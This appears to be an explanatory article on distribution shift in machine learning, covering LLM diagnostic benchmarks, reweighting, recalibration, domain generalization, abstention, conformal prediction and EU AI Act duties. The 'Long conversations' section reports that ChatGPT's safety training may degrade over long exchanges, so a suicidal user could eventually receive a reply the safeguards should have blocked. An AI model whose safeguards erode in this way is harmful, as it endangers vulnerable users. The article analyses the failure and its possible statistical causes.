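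The journal had published all of these cases, so the answers could have been in a model's training data. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, tested for this by setting aside the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. The system, then running on OpenAI's o3, did about as well on these as on the 248 older ones, so memorized answers can't explain most of its success. That check doesn't necessarily apply to GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Newer models usually have more recent training data, so fewer of the 56 cases would be new to them.

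Moving from the benchmark to a clinic would be another distribution shift. Every patient in the hard cases was seriously ill, and Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. The simulation was also simpler than a hospital. Another language model answered the system's questions from the case file and made up plausible results for any test the original doctors had not ordered. The physicians were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would refer cases like these to specialists. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

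A separate study, published in *Science* in spring 2026, used real emergency department cases, which are less likely to have appeared in training data because hospitals don't post patient records online. It tested o1, an older OpenAI model (epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026)). Given the patients' profiles and history, o1 got the diagnosis right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians (Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026)).

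High accuracy on new cases is good evidence that these models do more than recall. It doesn't measure robustness, though, because neither study compared the same model's accuracy before and after a change in how a hospital works. The closest comparison was between old and new journal cases, which were the same kind of case.

### When the familiar answer is missing

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct answer in multiple-choice medical questions with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the correct answer. A model that understood the case should reject the remaining options, but all six models tested did worse. Accuracy fell by 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, 16 for o3-mini and 38 for Llama 3.3 70B, which went from about 80% to 42%.

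Bedi and colleagues suspect that models match questions to familiar answers instead of reasoning. Some may, but the altered questions are also harder. Suppose a solver finds each wrong option convincing 5% of the time. On an ordinary question, the right option will usually look even more convincing, so the solver will rarely go wrong. With three wrong options and no right one, the solver must reject all three, which it will do only 86% of the time (0.95³). This added difficulty alone could explain a fall of 9 points (six questions for DeepSeek-R1), but a fall of 38 points is much harder to explain that way. Giving the altered questions to doctors would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

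The result may not hold for current models, because all six tested are old by the standards of late 2026 and the two that reason at length before answering lost the least. This weakness also can't affect results on Microsoft's benchmark, where the system has to name a diagnosis without a list of options.

A study in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026 found that language models were accurate about the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possibilities a doctor should consider beforehand (HealthDay, *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis*, 2026). The models tended to settle on one diagnosis too early when several were plausible, and the researchers judged them unready to make clinical decisions on their own (M3 Global Research).

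### Long conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged a failure that looks more like distribution shift. It wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might at first direct a suicidal user to a hotline but, after many messages, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI didn't say which models had this problem. GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default earlier that month.

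If most of the safety training consisted of short exchanges, a conversation of several hundred messages is unlike the training data. OpenAI did not publish the data needed to confirm this. Longer conversations also give the model more chances to break the rules, which could explain part of the effect. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of breaking the rules, a conversation with 100 replies has a 63% chance of containing at least one that does (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Only a rise in the rate per reply as the conversation continues would show that the safeguards had weakened.

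In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in long conversations that the company had picked for their difficulty. That is a substantial improvement as measured by OpenAI's own test, but the result doesn't cover the models released since.

### Unfamiliar, hard or sensitive to wording

A wrong answer from a language model can have at least three explanations, and they call for different experiments.

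Researchers have to change how common an input is while keeping the task the same to show that unfamiliarity is responsible. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Embers of Autoregression* with a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden sentence was likely and 13% when it was an improbable string of words, although decoding takes the same steps in both cases. The researchers later found that o1 did far better but still made more mistakes on improbable text.

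A model may fail because the task is hard. Comparing the model with people is a useful check, and this comparison resolved most of the ImageNet retest. Physicians missed most of the journal cases, so a model's errors on them are weak evidence of a gap in its training data.

A model is sensitive to wording if its output changes when the content of the input stays the same and only the form changes, as in the experiment that rewrote résumés for small language models. This overlaps with unfamiliarity, since an odd format may be rare in the training data, but a model can also give different answers to two common phrasings.

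Nori and colleagues describe a patient, hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal, who had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 focused on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan, and got the diagnosis wrong at an estimated cost of $3,431. Within the panel, the same model considered poisons available in a hospital, generated a question for the patient about hand sanitizer, and got the diagnosis right for $795. The training data was identical both times, so the first error evidently came from the method rather than a lack of knowledge. The researchers picked this single example, but it shows why a wrong answer alone can't establish that an input was out-of-distribution.

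### Changes that no training data contains

Broad training helps less against concept shift, because the input may look the same as before. Even if a language model were trained on every lending textbook, a clean credit report wouldn't show whether the government was reporting missed student loan payments at the time.

One advantage of a language model over a scorecard is that a user can state in the prompt that the reporting rules have changed. The model might then give less weight to a clean record, but determining how much less would still require repayment data.

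## What can be done about it?

The right remedy depends on what has changed and what data is available from the new setting. Tamang and colleagues sort methods for covariate shift by the data they require. A developer with labelled cases from the new setting can train an existing model further on them. A developer with only unlabelled inputs can still adapt the model if those inputs overlap with the training inputs. A developer with no data from the new setting can only try to train a model that will handle unfamiliar inputs.

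Other shifts need other remedies:

| What changed | What can help | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs (covariate shift) | Reweighting old cases | New inputs, and old cases of every kind that now occurs |
| The frequency of outcomes (label shift) | Adjusting all the predicted probabilities | The new frequency, or a good estimate of it |
| The relation between input and outcome (concept shift) | Recalibrating or retraining | Outcomes from after the change |
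| The set of classes (semantic shift) | Abstaining | A way to recognize the new inputs |

A fix designed for one kind of shift may not work for another. For example, reweighting data on subprime mortgages from the late 1990s to resemble those of 2006 would not have corrected the models that predicted defaults, because loans with the same recorded features had become riskier.

### Reweighting old cases

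Under covariate shift, the old cases still have the right outcomes but occur in the wrong proportions. Reweighting, also called importance weighting, counts each old case w(x) times:

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x)

A kind of case that is three times as common in use as in training gets a weight, w(x), of 3. Multiplying p_train(x) by w(x) gives p_use(x), so a weighted average over the training cases estimates the unweighted average over the cases seen in use.

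Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled cases, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. The model is wrong on 5% of group A and 30% of group B, which makes 7.5% overall. In the new setting the groups are equally common, so the expected error is 17.5%. Each A case gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.556, and each B case a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5:

weighted error = (900 × 0.556 × 0.05 + 100 × 5 × 0.30) / 1,000 = 17.5%

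The answer is right, but it now depends heavily on 100 cases. A common measure of the lost precision is

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.556² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360

The weighted data is therefore about as informative as roughly 360 cases from the new setting. If only 10 of the 1,000 cases had come from group B, each would count 50 times and the effective sample size would shrink to about 40. With no B cases, the formula would divide by zero, and the data would contain no information about group B.

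In practice the developer has to estimate w(x). One way is to use the classifier that separates old cases from new ones. If it was trained on equal numbers of each and gives a case a probability c of being new, the weight is c/(1 − c). A B case should get c = 5/6, and so a weight of 5. With many features, the classifier may separate the two sets almost perfectly, and then a handful of old cases carry nearly all the weight.

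The developer can also train on the weighted cases. This helps most when the model is too simple to be right everywhere, like the straight line fitted to curved data, because the weights make the line fit better where the new cases lie. A flexible model that already fits both regions gains little.

### Recalibrating and retraining

After a concept shift, the old outcomes are out of date and the developer needs new ones. The cheapest way to use them is recalibration, which keeps the model and corrects its probabilities. The developer collects recent cases with known outcomes, fits

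corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds

and puts every later prediction through the formula. If a is −0.5 and b is 0.8, a predicted risk of 80% becomes 65%. With few outcomes it is safer to fix b at 1 and estimate only a. Even then, 200 recent cases of which 40 had the outcome are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 15% to 26%.

Recalibration leaves the ranking of cases unchanged as long as b is positive. It suits a model like the one for LendingClub loans, which still ranked borrowers as well as before, but it can't repair a ranking that has deteriorated. If the ranking has deteriorated, the developer has to fit a new model to recent cases, test it on later ones, compare it with the old model, and set the decision thresholds again.

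Rahman and Tabassum compared these options on their 1.35 million loans. They trained a model on loans issued before 2010, then simulated its use in each year from 2010 to 2018:

| Updates | Average AUROC | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.608 | 0.035 |
| Recalibration every year | 0.608 | 0.026 |
| Retraining every year | 0.661 | 0.025 |
| One retraining and two recalibrations, triggered by a rule | 0.641 | 0.032 |

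Recalibration removed about a quarter of the calibration error but did not improve the ranking. Retraining once, at the right time, improved the ranking more than half as much as retraining nine times. However, the researchers picked the rule's thresholds using the same nine years, so a lender choosing them in advance would probably do worse. The original model was also trained on only two and a half years of early loans, so some of the benefit of retraining may have come from more data rather than newer data.

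Yearly recalibration also made the model's performance vary more from year to year than making no updates did. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that a flexible correction fitted to one year's loans picks up some of that year's noise. With only nine years of data, the difference could be due to chance, but Upstart had a similar problem when its models reacted too strongly to recent defaults.

Retraining can make a model worse if its own predictions have affected the outcomes in the new training data. Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% risk of deteriorating without treatment. A model correctly predicts this risk and alerts the staff, who step in early, and only 20 patients deteriorate. A new model trained on these records predicts a 20% risk for similar patients. If the hospital sends alerts only for risks above 30%, the staff no longer step in early, and 40 of the next 100 patients deteriorate.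 The records used for retraining were accurate, but they didn't show what would have happened without the alerts.

If a hospital records which patients got an alert and what staff did about it, the developer can try to separate the effect of treatment from the patient's underlying risk. Withholding alerts for a few randomly chosen patients would separate them more reliably, but a hospital can rarely justify that. Lenders and employers can more easily experiment by accepting some applicants the model would reject, which also shows them outcomes they would otherwise not see.

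### Training for settings nobody has seen

A developer with data from several hospitals might hope to train a model that works at the next one without any data from it. Researchers call this domain generalization. Many of the methods add a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = average training loss + λ · difference between the training settings

Some training methods add an adjustable penalty that favours models that behave alike in every training setting. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, suspected that inconsistent experiments had made it impossible to tell whether such methods helped. They built DomainBed, a testbed with seven datasets that each cover several settings. The standard experiment leaves one setting out of training and tests the model on it. When carefully implemented, ordinary training without such a penalty achieved state-of-the-art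 results on every dataset.

They also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing settings such as λ. A developer can't tune λ on labels from the new hospital, because the method is meant for cases where there are none.

The choice matters most when a shortcut is strong. One DomainBed test uses handwritten digits in two colours, where the label depends on the digit. Colour matches the label 90% of the time in one setting, 80% in another and only 10% in the third, while the digit's shape matches it 75% of the time in all three. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that fourteen standard methods, including ordinary training, were right on only 20–28% of images from the third setting after training on the first two. Guessing would have scored 50%. The new method the paper proposes reached 60%, still below the 75% that shape alone would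 give. As with the hospital marker, a developer who picks the model with the best score on the training settings will pick one that relies on colour.

Later work has tried to improve the penalty. *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching* (2023) compares the whole spread of losses in each setting instead of the average, and reports better results on DomainBed than methods that use averages. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) argues that a penalty can raise training error so much that the model gets worse everywhere, so it uses the penalty only to choose among models that already fit the training data about as well as possible.

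Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, attribute the mixed results to a trade-off between fitting the data and keeping the model simple. They recommend a simpler approach, ordinary training with regularization, which is a standard way of discouraging complicated models. They suggest choosing the strength of the regularization by leaving out one setting at a time. For example, a group of five hospitals would train on four and test on the fifth, repeat this for each hospital, and keep the strength with the best average result. This takes little effort and measures performance at a hospital the model hasn't seen, but it doesn't protect against a change that none of the five hospitals has experienced.

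### Letting the model abstain

Instead of making the model better on difficult cases, a developer can let it decline them. Abstention sends a case to a person or a safe default, usually when the model's confidence is below a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer errors but also fewer decisions. If the reviewer is reliable, the model should abstain whenever

chance of error × cost of an error > cost of a review

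If an error costs $1,000 and a review costs $50, a model should abstain and send the input for review when the chance of error exceeds 5%. This works only if the model's confidence is well calibrated, and distribution shift can destroy that calibration.

In the marker example, a 90% confidence threshold makes the classifier abstain whenever the sign and the marker disagree. On the training data it would decide 77% of cases and get 1.3% of those wrong, but at the new hospital it decides 50% and gets 20% of those wrong. Abstaining is still worthwhile there, since the classifier would otherwise be wrong on half of all patients, but the error rate is about 15 times what the developer had reason to expect.

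Conformal prediction offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on calibration. The model gives a set of possible labels, and the set contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The procedure has three steps:

- Take 99 labelled cases that the model did not train on, and score each as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label.
- Sort the scores and find the 90th smallest, say 0.7.
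- For a new case, include every label whose score is at most 0.7, meaning every label with a probability of at least 30%.

If the new case comes from the same distribution, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the sets will be larger. A set that contains two diagnoses is a natural reason to ask a doctor.

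The guarantee is an average over everyone. If 90% of people are in group A and the rest are in group B, the prediction sets could contain the right label for 95% of group A and only 45% of group B, and the average would still be 90%. If the groups became equally common, the average would fall to 70%.

In 2019 the statistician Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues published a version for covariate shift, which weights each old score by w(x). It also adds the new case's weight to the total, treating its score as higher than all the others. Suppose the 100 old cases include only one from group B, and half of new cases come from that group. The old B case has a weight of about 50, the 99 A cases have about 50 between them, and a new B case adds another 50. The new case then has a third of the total weight, so no threshold can cover 90%, and the set has to include every label. This is sensible, because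 one example is too few to support a guarantee. But the method needs the right weights, and a concept shift invalidates both versions.

### Who reviews the difficult cases, and who waits

When a model abstains, it passes the decision to a reviewer, so the result depends on that reviewer. In one case, a Waymo car sent a remote worker a query about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals, and the worker gave the wrong answer.

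Reviewers do particularly badly when they can see a wrong suggestion. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 46% of the time when it was wrong. The figures for inexperienced radiologists were about 80% and 20%. This tendency to rely too much on a machine's output is called automation bias.

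The experiment is a warning about asking people to check every output. Abstention is different because the model can withhold its guess, so the reviewer starts without a wrong answer in view. That makes it more promising than a general instruction to watch for mistakes, but it doesn't help with errors the model makes confidently and never passes to a reviewer.

Referral also delays the decision for the person whose case it is. Suppose a model refers 5% of group A and 40% of group B, which makes up 10% of applicants. Group B then accounts for 47% of referrals. If a review takes ten days, applicants in group B wait four days on average and those in group A wait half a day. The model might be equally accurate for both groups on the cases it decides, in which case an audit of its errors would miss this difference.

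Lowering the threshold for group B would replace delays with errors. Reviewing cases faster and collecting more data on group B are better options. Google changed its process in Thailand so that a specialist looked at the rejected photographs before any patient had to travel, which moved much of the burden from patients to staff. Organizations that use abstention should at least measure waiting times by group.

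The "safe default" for uncertain cases also needs scrutiny. A lender that refuses everyone its model is unsure about protects itself but disadvantages applicants with little credit history.

### Limits on use

Organizations can avoid having to detect many unfamiliar inputs by using a system only where they have evidence that it works. Engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions a system is meant to work in. Dario and colleagues trace the term to automotive safety and describe how Europe's aviation regulator adapted it to cover restrictions on environment, geography and time of day. They also note that companies often turn to machine learning because nobody can write a full specification of the task, in which case the conditions are hard to specify too.

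Even a partial list of operating conditions can be useful. For a mammography model, it could include the make of each machine and its software version. If Mia's list had specified version 1.7, the Scottish upgrade to 1.8 would have required a new test before anyone relied on the model's recommendations. The list for the phone-interview software could have specified speech in English. But a list includes only the conditions someone thought of, and the importance of a software version may have become obvious only afterwards.

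*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes how safety engineers build on these conditions. They write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe in its stated environment, and update it for as long as the system runs. They also write an update strategy that specifies how to respond immediately when a monitor raises an alert, how to assess the alert's impact, and how to fix the cause. The approach comes from work on vehicles and robots, but most of it could apply to other systems.

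Before relying on a model at a new site, an organization can run it silently, on live cases but without showing staff the output. Researchers in London used such a trial to discover that Google's mammography system would recall too many women. A silent trial can measure how often a model flags cases much sooner than it can measure how many cancers the model catches. If a model flags 12% of cases, 500 cases are enough to measure that rate to within about 3 percentage points. But if 1% of women have cancer, 5,000 screenings include about 50 cancers, and an observed detection rate of 90% would still be uncertain by about 8 points either way.

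Silent trials also produce records that are safe to use for recalibration, because staff don't see the alerts and so the model can't have influenced the outcomes. But this also means the trials can't show how staff will respond to the alerts.

An organization also needs a way to stop using a model that starts to fail. With Mia at its local threshold, a rule to suspend it when its monthly recall rate passed 15% would have caused no false alarm before the Scottish software upgrade and would have triggered in the first month after it. Agreeing beforehand on the limit and on who can suspend the model avoids an argument while a waiting list grows. The organization must also keep a fallback available, because a screening service that has let half of its readers go can't return to double reading immediately.

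### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act will make several of these practices compulsory. Its strictest requirements are for high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples. After a 2026 amendment, these requirements apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in the Act's Annex III, which covers hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

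Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires systems to be accurate and robust to an "appropriate" level and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider (usually its developer) must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into its future inputs. Under Article 13, the instructions must state the expected accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Given the Scottish evaluation, a new software version on the mammography machine seems to be one such circumstance.

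Article 14 of the AI Act requires a design that lets people override the system or stop it in a safe state, and that helps them stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the awareness requirement for focusing on providers and neglecting design and working conditions as causes of the bias. A reviewer who has 30 seconds per case may approve the system's output without checking it, even if they know about automation bias.

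Article 26 also requires the organization that uses the system to monitor how it operates and, if the organization controls the input data, to make sure the data is sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If the organization has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules they already have under financial law.

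Under Article 72, providers must also collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan. It is less clear when this duty begins. The amended text on ai-act-law.eu postpones the sections that define high-risk systems and set their requirements, but not the chapter that contains Article 72. The duty would therefore have applied since August 2026, but with little effect until the postponed sections apply, because they define the systems it covers.

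None of these articles sets a numerical level of accuracy or robustness. Whether a recall rate that jumps from 10% to 24% counts as consistent performance is open to interpretation. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal difficulties and shortcomings in the robustness rules. Technical standards should supply some of the detail, but they are late. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one standard for the Act, on quality management.

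The Act may also discourage updates to older models. Under *Article 111*, if a high-risk system is already on the market when the requirements take effect, they apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate rule. *Recital 177* equates such a change with a "substantial modification", a term the Act uses elsewhere. Rebuilding a model around new features might qualify, though routine recalibration may well not. A lender could then avoid the new requirements by leaving an ageing scorecard unchanged.
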